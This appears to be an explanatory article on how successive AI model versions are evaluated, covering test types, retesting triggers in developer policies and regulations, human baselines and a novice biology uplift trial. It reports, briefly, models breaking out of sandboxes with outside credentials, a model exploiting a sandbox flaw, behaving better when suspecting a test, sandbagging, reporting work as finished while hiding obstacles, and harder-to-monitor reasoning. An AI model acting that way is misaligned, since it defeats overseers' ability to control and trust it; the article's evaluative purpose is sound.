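# Evaluating successive versions of an AI model: baselines, reference systems, change over time and hazard grades

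## What is tested when a new model version appears

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, release them in successive versions, usually with the same family name and a new number. Each version joins or replaces an earlier one. Around the time of release, the developer tests what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its protections work. Evaluating successive versions means comparing these results with earlier ones to find out what has changed and whether the change matters for safety.

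New versions come quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases by four companies between 9 and 18 November. Smaller updates arrive in between and attract less notice. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had three versions of a model under the name GPT-6 Luna within 37 days. The first got an appendix, dated 22 September 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. An updated Luna followed on 7 October with its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the company's index of such reports, lists a further Luna update dated 29 October.

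### What counts as a version

In pre-training, a developer trains a model to predict an enormous collection of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows some instructions and declines others. A developer can make a new version by returning to any of these stages. Repeating pre-training is slow and expensive, while training an existing model further is cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* explains that the company built that programming model on an update to its general reasoning model. A developer can also make variants at different prices, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, which has Sol (the flagship), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (fastest and cheapest to run). Or it can keep the same weights and change a setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

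Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 both have training data that ends in June 2026. The shared date is consistent with two rounds of further training on one base model, but does not prove it.

A model version is one particular set of weights and settings in a model series, and a snapshot is a fixed version with its own identifier. (Anthropic also uses "snapshot" for copies saved partway through training.) The family name does not reliably identify either. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its programming tool Codex kept using the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, therefore distinguishes them by month.

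"The model" can also mean a product, with filters and tools around the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable is for all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A user of Fable 5.2 may therefore be reading another model's answer, and a test of the weights alone would not detect this substitution.

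### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries and has good tools. Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities its models could find again. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do. In one, Anthropic placed the same models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which the models could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Some of the improvement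 could therefore be due to the model behaving better because it suspected a test, but how much cannot be determined from the percentages alone.

A safeguard evaluation tests the measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusal training or a filter on inputs and outputs. A common form uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran automated attackers that read the model's replies and change tactics over several turns. If the attackers are allowed *n* attacks, the defence succeeds only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test on the model without its production filters, so the result covers only one of the product's layers of protection.

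The same subject can fall under more than one of these headings. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues for developers of the most powerful models, lists the ability to deceive among capabilities and the tendency to deceive among propensities. A single "deception score" would blur the difference between a model that can lie well but almost never does and one that lies often but clumsily. Developers' reports partly follow this division. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters for dangerous capabilities and for safeguards.

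### How a test is set up

Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark needs a harness, the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, budget and scoring code). The harness can affect the result as much as the model does. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the Codex harness that the model uses to operate a computer, and credited the two together with making tasks 1.9 times faster. That figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's weights.

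A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Getting a model to show its full capability is called elicitation. Under the EU code, developers should adjust the computing time, tools and prompts, and train the model on the task where useful. Samwald and colleagues ask them to at least match the effort a realistic wrongdoer would make. They also want testers to guard against sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms.

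A model that refuses to write an exploit scores zero even if it could have written one. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only version, trained to answer without refusing, and use it to measure capability apart from safeguards. The results can still be unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of automated influence campaigns in which the helpful-only variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too high on it to be told apart, and its targets were simulated people.

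The reasoning effort used in each test also matters. For the August version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort, because most use happens at that setting, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but the safety scores don't cover the setting in which the model is most capable.

### Why "is it safer?" has no single number

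In a hypothetical comparison of two versions, A and B, testers give the helpful-only variant of each the same 100 exploit-writing tasks. They then send the ordinary variants 1,000 harmful requests of the same kind and 1,000 harmless ones, and watch each version carry out 1,000 office tasks with limited permissions.

| Invented results | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit tasks solved, of 100 | 20 | 60 |
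| Harmful requests refused, of 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Office tasks in which the model exceeds its permissions, of 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Harmful requests that end in a working exploit, of 1,000 | 20 | 30 |

The last row multiplies the number of harmful requests each model lets through by its success rate on them. A lets 100 through and succeeds at a fifth, which gives 20 working exploits. B lets only 50 through but succeeds at three fifths, which gives 30. B therefore produces 50% more working exploits than A, even though it refuses more and oversteps less. To match A's 20, B would have to refuse about 967 of the 1,000 harmful requests.

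The gap widens when an attacker keeps trying. If an attacker rewords a refused request up to ten times, and each wording has the same independent chance of getting through, A answers 65% of the time and B 40%. Multiplying by the rates of success gives a working exploit in about 13% of cases with A and 24% with B. If a filter in front of B stops four out of five harmful answers, B's 30 exploits in the single-attempt case fall to 6, well below A's 20 without a filter. So B's weights are more dangerous than A's, but a product built on B could be less dangerous than one built on A. The product built on B would also annoy users more, because B refuses more harmless questions.

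Comparisons of real versions give equally mixed results. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more inclined to act as its developers and users intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It also resists jailbreaks better. But it is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's highest grade for cyber capability, and it is harder to monitor because it has more control over the written reasoning that monitors read. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of the next release in the series. Most alignment results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but resistance to jailbreaks was weaker, which led the company to adjust what the models refuse. The models also more often reported work as finished without mentioning known obstacles. Thezvi argues that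 similar scores are bad news, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. This is his judgement rather than a measured result, though OpenAI did see more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

The answer also depends on which older model the new one is compared with. In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

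### Who does the testing

Developers run most of the tests themselves. They have the weights, the helpful-only variants and the training records, but they also have a product to sell. Outside testers have no such stake, but they can use only the access the developer grants. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, the underlying model was tested by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own) and Frontier Design. The UK institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, evaluated GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Governments sometimes seek testing themselves. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted to allow for capability assessments.

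External evaluators do find problems, as when one of Anthropic's partners caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to read files elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low in severity. The EU code requires independent evaluation unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the developer searches in good time and finds nobody qualified.

Outside testers may not see the version that users get. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's work for that release used an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic shipped. Testing a stronger version tends to err on the side of caution, but testing a weaker one would tend to understate the released model's risks.

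### The sequence of tasks

Getting from a new version to a usable finding takes eight tasks, each with its own question.

1. Decide whether to test: has enough changed, in the model or around it, that the earlier results no longer cover it?
2. Choose baselines: against what level of performance, such as that of experts, of people without AI or of the previous version, should a score count as high or low?
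3. Choose a reference system: which system that someone has already assessed is close enough to the new version for a direct comparison on the same tests?
4. Make the scores comparable: would the two versions still differ if both ran under the same conditions?
5. Follow the trend: does the new version continue the path of its predecessors or depart from it?
6. Look for regressions: which capabilities or safe behaviours of the older version has the newer one lost?
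7. Grade the hazard: how much harm could this version make possible, and does it reach a level at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards?
8. Report: what did the testers find, about exactly which version, and is that the version people use?

These do not have to run strictly in order. Under the EU code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable adds safeguards and then assesses the model again from the start.

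The report on a modest update can cover most of the list in a few pages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two snapshots of its predecessor, from August and October. The new version beat the August snapshot on every test in the main set but did slightly worse than the October one on four, including mental health and emotional reliance. A comparison with the August snapshot alone would have shown no regressions. OpenAI kept the "High" hazard grade it had given GPT-5 in biology and chemistry, and relied on near-final copies of the model to rule out that grade in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

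A full round takes much longer. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 69 days after Fable 5.1, so a round of that length would take up about two fifths of the time between them. The updates to GPT-6 Luna came 15 and 22 days apart, which is too little time for a full round.

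## Deciding when a version must be tested again

A full round of testing can take longer than the time between releases, so developers need a rule for deciding which versions to test again and which can rely on an earlier version's results. The trigger for new tests may be an amount of training, a period of time, a rise in test scores or a change in what users can do with the model. Testing too often leads to rushed tests, but a dangerous capability can appear between rounds that are too far apart.

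### Anthropic's move from fixed triggers to periodic reports

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Under version 1, the company had to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses 2.5 times as much training computation as the last one tested, and better algorithms make that computation twice as productive, effective compute is 2.5 × 2 = 5 times as large. The company must then test again because the increase exceeds the fourfold threshold, although neither change alone would have reached it.

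Version 1 also called for a 6x buffer, meaning that the tests had to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If a model falls just short of setting off the warning, effective compute may grow fourfold by the next test, which still leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before the dangerous level. With a buffer of only 3x, a model could pass that level before anyone tested it again.

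Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In October 2024, it admitted there that it had not fully followed version 1. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late because it was improving elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts by the model. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The buffer matters much more than the three-day delay, because testing at every 4x is safe only if the warning comes more than 4x early.

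Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation (getting results from the model). It also added a quick check before the expensive tests. Under version 2.2 (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training) and other elicitation improvements. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ordered an assessment.

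Comparing each new version with the last fully tested model, rather than the last release, prevents a series of small increases from adding up to a large one without a new test. If three successive versions each triple effective compute, none reaches the 4x threshold for retesting when compared with its predecessor, even though the total increase is 27x. Compared with the last fully tested model, the second version is already at 9x and must be tested again.

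But effective compute is hard to measure. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as the improvement in a pre-trained model's performance that K times the training computation would have brought. Testers would have to establish how scores rise with computation, then find the amount of computation that corresponds to the new model's score. Multiplying computation by algorithmic gain is a simplification of this procedure. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. A different mix could give a different multiple for the same model.

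The measure also leaves out what happens after pre-training. Anthropic had no metric for the gains from fine-tuning, so it counted them in calendar time. Two months of intensive fine-tuning would therefore set off neither trigger, even if the model became much better at dangerous tasks, and the model would be tested again only at the officer's discretion.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, moved the main obligation to a regular report. In version 3.1 (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release. Each report covers all models publicly available at the time, and internal models that pose significant additional risks. It sets out what the models can do, how they could cause catastrophic harm, what protections are in place and how much risk remains.

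Between reports, two events require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a model changes the analysis. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic considers "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report. The other is a finding that an internal model poses significant additional risks, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Models that the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research always count. The section on scope and timing contains no compute multiple. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, changed the rules for these off-cycle updates again, but Anthropic says only that it refined its approach to the risks of individual models.

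Unlike a calendar interval, a compute multiple adjusts to the pace of progress. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute triples in six months, which is below the old trigger. If the pace doubled, so that one year brought what now takes two, effective compute would increase 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, and a six-month reporting interval would cover a ninefold increase instead of a threefold one.

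Anthropic still publishes system cards between Risk Reports, so a version that does not call for an off-cycle update may still have been tested. But the overall argument that the risk is acceptable can become outdated. At the 69-day pace of Fable 5.1 and 5.2, two or three versions could appear within six months. Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic was right to consider a version not significantly more capable. Anthropic promises an outside review roughly once a year, but it covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were sound, so it could catch a missed deadline more easily than a mistaken judgement about capability.

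Anthropic has also used a particular model's capabilities as the trigger for a new assessment. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had decided that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic explained that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Because of its promise, Anthropic had to examine the risk even when its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed the threshold.

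### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's approach starts from the risks that its existing protections do not cover. Version 2 of its policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes the protections against a risk and the evidence that they work. The policy covers four kinds of deployment in particular:

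- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally
- any agentic system, meaning one that can carry out tasks by itself, that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant ones that only OpenAI's staff use
- an existing model whose conditions of use change significantly, for example when OpenAI releases its weights
- a small update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

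A model can therefore need new tests even if its weights stay the same. Once the weights are public, for example, an attacker can train away the model's refusals. But OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from a model below its "High" threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

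This rule is partly circular, because an update has to be measured to find out whether its gain is unexpectedly large. OpenAI deals with this by dividing its capability tests into two kinds. Scalable Evaluations are automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI runs them on every model that the framework covers before release. Deep Dives are slower studies, such as laboratory experiments, attacks by human experts or evaluations by outside organisations.

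One of the automated tests has 350 questions about problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Results like these go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

OpenAI introduced this division because it was releasing models more often. Its weakness is that a misleadingly low automated score may give the group no reason to look further. OpenAI plans to check the automated tests against periodic deep dives. It also treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and says it will reassess its evaluations as elicitation techniques improve. A better way of prompting could therefore be a reason to retest a model that has not changed.

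The framework dates from April 2025, when OpenAI expected to revise it before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest grade. GPT-6 Astra has since reached that grade in cybersecurity, so the 2025 wording may no longer fully describe the company's practice.

### The EU code and two state laws

The EU code also combines light evaluations with full assessments. Under Measure 1.2, a developer runs light evaluations at trigger points it defines, for example by time, training computation, stage of development or level of user access. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the code's standards for full evaluations. The developer must carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

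Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies the model's risks to the EU's AI Office, if it has reason to think that the justification no longer holds. Reasons might include a serious incident, or a change in the model's capabilities due to further training, new tools or more computation per answer. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before users get the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, unless nothing has changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe" to one already assessed.

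California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

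The law requires large developers to explain in their own published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. It does not define the term, whereas European rail rules list criteria for a significant change. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, treats modified models in much the same way. Neither law prescribes a particular capability test for a modified version.

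### One update under each rule

A hypothetical update illustrates the differences. A developer fully tested a model two months ago and has since trained it further on the same pre-trained base. In a quick test, the new version solves 35 of 100 exploit-writing tasks, up from 20. The developer has never graded the model as High in cybersecurity.

| Rule | What the update would require |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | No new tests yet: pre-training has not changed, and three months have not passed |
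| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No comprehensive assessment, unless the responsible officer orders one |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | A published discussion, if Anthropic considers the model significantly more capable |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The automated tests, if the gain is unexpectedly large or the model could plausibly reach High |
| EU code | A full assessment before release, if the gain materially undermines the earlier justification |
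| California's SB 53 | A transparency report, if the update is substantial by the developer's own criteria |

The fixed triggers miss the update because they are based on computation and months, and neither measures the gain from further training. The later rules can catch it, but only if the developer decides that a rise from 20 to 35 is significant. A developer could reduce this discretion by running the quick test on every version and stating in advance how large a rise would require a full round.

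### Do results for GPT-5 Thinking cover GPT-5 Pro?

A developer can also make a model more capable without further training. GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5 Thinking run with additional parallel computation to produce an answer. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for Pro because it considered the results for Thinking a good proxy. Critics objected to this practice when GPT-5.4 Pro came out without a system card. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version.

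There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. Two settings of the same model share their weights, so they should refuse similar requests and treat users similarly. A new test may also make no practical difference. If OpenAI already treats Thinking as High in biology and applies the corresponding safeguards to Pro, confirming that Pro is also High would not change them.

The critics have a strong argument on capability, however. OpenAI says in its own framework that capability tests should use the "highest-capability tier of system settings", to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Parallel computation can greatly increase the chance of success. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts. If it makes eight attempts and can reliably recognise a correct one, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The gain is smaller when the attempts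 tend to fail for the same reason, or when the model can't tell which answer is right. These numbers are invented, not measurements of Pro, but they show how a test of single attempts could understate what a parallel setting can do.

Results for Thinking are therefore better evidence about Pro's refusals than about its most dangerous capabilities. They are least useful when Thinking scores just below a threshold, because Pro might cross it. Running the automated capability tests on Pro would address much of this uncertainty without a deep dive.

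### What OpenAI retested in the October updates

The question of whether to retest arose again in autumn 2026, this time because OpenAI had updated the models themselves, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's card for the 7 October updates covers disallowed content (including for users under 18 and in images), jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), health, factual errors and alignment. The alignment tests include whether a model obeys restrictions and warnings, and whether it deceives users about obstacles to its work.

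This is a wide range of behaviour to report on 15 days after the first versions. Retesting it makes sense because further training can alter how a model behaves even when its capabilities barely change. But behavioural tests do not show whether October's hazard grades were based on new capability tests or on September's results. Under the framework, OpenAI could rely on the earlier results if the updates had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards did not address.

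The August update to GPT-5.6 is a clearer example of what OpenAI repeats and what it carries over. OpenAI ran new safety and capability tests on the updated Sol and Luna. Both models exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four biology tests for High and on neither of the two for Critical. OpenAI therefore kept the family's grades and carried over the safeguards from the original release. Some of those safeguards, such as filters, are separate from the weights and can stay the same when the model changes. But refusals depend on the weights, so it was important that OpenAI retested resistance to jailbreaks without the full set of production safeguards.

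A problem with the test can also make earlier results unreliable. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added performance figures to the card's appendix on Sol and Luna. Anyone using the original HealthBench scores as a baseline for Sol or Luna would have been comparing them with incorrect scores. A retesting trigger based on computation would not catch this kind of error. The EU code comes closer because it treats evidence that an earlier assessment was materially inaccurate as a reason to update the Model Report.

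A larger release gets a fuller review. On 17 November, OpenAI published a new assessment of GPT-6.2 covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The biology tests address both the High and Critical grades, while the self-improvement tests address High.

When updates follow each other as closely as Luna's did, each one can look too small to need a full round of testing. Suppose Luna's three versions solved 20, 29 and 38 of 100 exploit tasks. Each update would add only nine tasks, but together they would nearly double the score. To catch this, OpenAI would have to compare each new version with the last one it had tested in depth, as Anthropic did under version 2 of its policy.

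## Choosing baselines: people, earlier tools and earlier models

A rise from 20 to 38 solved exploit tasks out of 100 shows that a model has improved, but testers need a baseline to judge whether 38 is a lot. Four baselines matter most for successive versions, and each helps testers answer a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Invented result, out of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People doing the same tasks | Is the model as good as those who do this work? | The model solves 38, experts solve 60 |
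| People with ordinary tools but no AI | How much does the model help a person? | Novices solve 30 with the model, 8 with a search engine |
| The previous version | What has changed since the last release? | The new version solves 38, the old one 29 |
| The world at a fixed date | How much has AI added since then? | Novices solve 30 with the model, 6 with the tools of 2021 |

On these figures, the model performs well below an expert but almost quadruples what a novice can do. Comparing the model with its previous version is usually easiest because the developer can still run the old one, but the comparison doesn't show how dangerous either version is.

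Published reports do not always make the baseline clear. "Uplift" normally means how much better people do a task with a model than without it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it is referring to a change in performance between model versions. An uplift of nine tasks could therefore describe the third row of the table or something like the second.

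### Testing people on the same tasks

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took a test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for their results, the resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. Each of these details can change the conclusion drawn from comparing the model with people.

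A baseline from a small sample of experts can be too imprecise to compare with a model's score. Suppose five experts average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points between individuals. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all such experts runs from about 41% to 79%. With 50 experts, it would run from 56% to 64%. A model that scores 70% is better than the average expert in the second case, but in the first case the sample is too small to tell.

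A larger sample does not help if it contains the wrong people. If specialists in the tested field score 75% and experts from neighbouring fields score 40%, a half-and-half sample averages 57.5%. A model that scores 65% appears to beat "experts", although it is ten points behind the specialists. Choosing the wrong novices can instead understate how much a model helps. Students who have already spent months in a laboratory need less help than true beginners, so they may gain less from the model.

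Participants' knowledge of the study can also bias its results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 published papers, with and without an AI agent. The agent helped them finish sooner and recover when they got stuck, and the effect was statistically significant. But all five were coauthors of the study and knew when they had the agent, so they may have unintentionally worked differently. The team published detailed session logs, which let outsiders check what happened but do not remove the bias. Five people were also too few to show whether the agent helped in every field or only in some.

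Pay affects how hard people try. A flat fee gives participants little reason to persist with a difficult problem, and an hourly wage gives them no reason to hurry. A bonus for correct answers comes closer to the motivation of a professional, or of an attacker who wants to succeed. Time limits matter for similar reasons. If experts solve 40% of the tasks in an hour and 75% in a day, a model that solves 55% is either better or worse than they are, depending on which limit the developer chose. (METR uses the time that skilled people need as its scale for the difficulty of tasks.)

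People and models also need to be scored the same way. OpenAI's virology test gives no credit for a partly correct answer. A person who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time will get all five statements in a question right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), if the errors are independent. If testers marked people statement by statement and the model question by question, they would set the human baseline about 30 points too high, and the model would look safer than it is. Graders should not know whether an answer came from a person or a model.

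A developer can reuse a good human baseline for later versions as long as the tasks, time limits and scoring stay the same, which makes the cost easier to justify. When a human baseline is impractical, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks the developer to explain why and to give another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

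To measure how much a model helps people, testers need a group that works without it. If they assign participants at random, the two groups differ only by chance at the start, and a large enough difference at the end is probably due to the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help novices with the steps of viral reverse genetics, the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The first of its five tasks was an easier one with pipettes. Three others formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The remaining task was to measure RNA.

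The team recruited adults in the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of prior hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. They received an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, and attended an average of 37.

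Before being randomly assigned to two groups, all participants had four hours of training in using language models. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the team blocked chatbots and even AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 had the internet and all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the assessors did not know who had used AI.

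Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help.

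The individual tasks suggest that the models helped a little. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). That result is significant at the conventional 0.05 level, but not at the stricter 0.005 level that *Principles and Guidelines* sets for new causal claims. It also leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions after random assignment, so the remaining groups may differ in more than their access to AI.

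The team pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian statistical model and estimated that AI models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. However, the team added this analysis post hoc, after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. The estimate also applies to a typical single task rather than the whole sequence.

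How much a factor of 1.42 matters depends on the starting rate. It would raise a 5% success rate to about 7%, but a 50% rate to 71%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason. It gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths, which would be far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks because heart attacks kill many more people.

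The trial is more informative about where the models helped and where they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached every step except the final one in cloning. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

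*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power. After a trial run with volunteers, it recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's work, on the grounds that regulators and designers do not currently need a yes-or-no answer. The step-by-step data from Boston support this approach. But a developer that must decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help does need such an answer, and a description without an estimate of the effect's size would leave much of it to judgement.

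### Why a 2025 result does not settle the question for later models

The participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the model version fixed throughout a study. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants the models a real novice would have had, including new releases. This is more realistic, but the result reflects a changing mixture of models, so it cannot serve as a baseline for any one of them.

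The paper came out on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session. At the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases, three new versions could have appeared in that time.

Later models could also help by making fewer errors in DNA sequences, which better training or specialised software can correct. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer of these errors. Users may improve too, since 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But a better model may not improve people's manual skill. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to connect the tasks into one project, so its success rates could overstate what novices could do alone. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

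The trial is still useful for deciding when to run another. A developer could test each new version on the problems that the 2025 models got wrong, such as choosing DNA fragments. If the version makes the same mistakes, a modest effect is still a reasonable guess. If it solves those problems, one known obstacle is gone, and the old estimate is no longer a safe basis for a decision.

### Fixed and moving baselines

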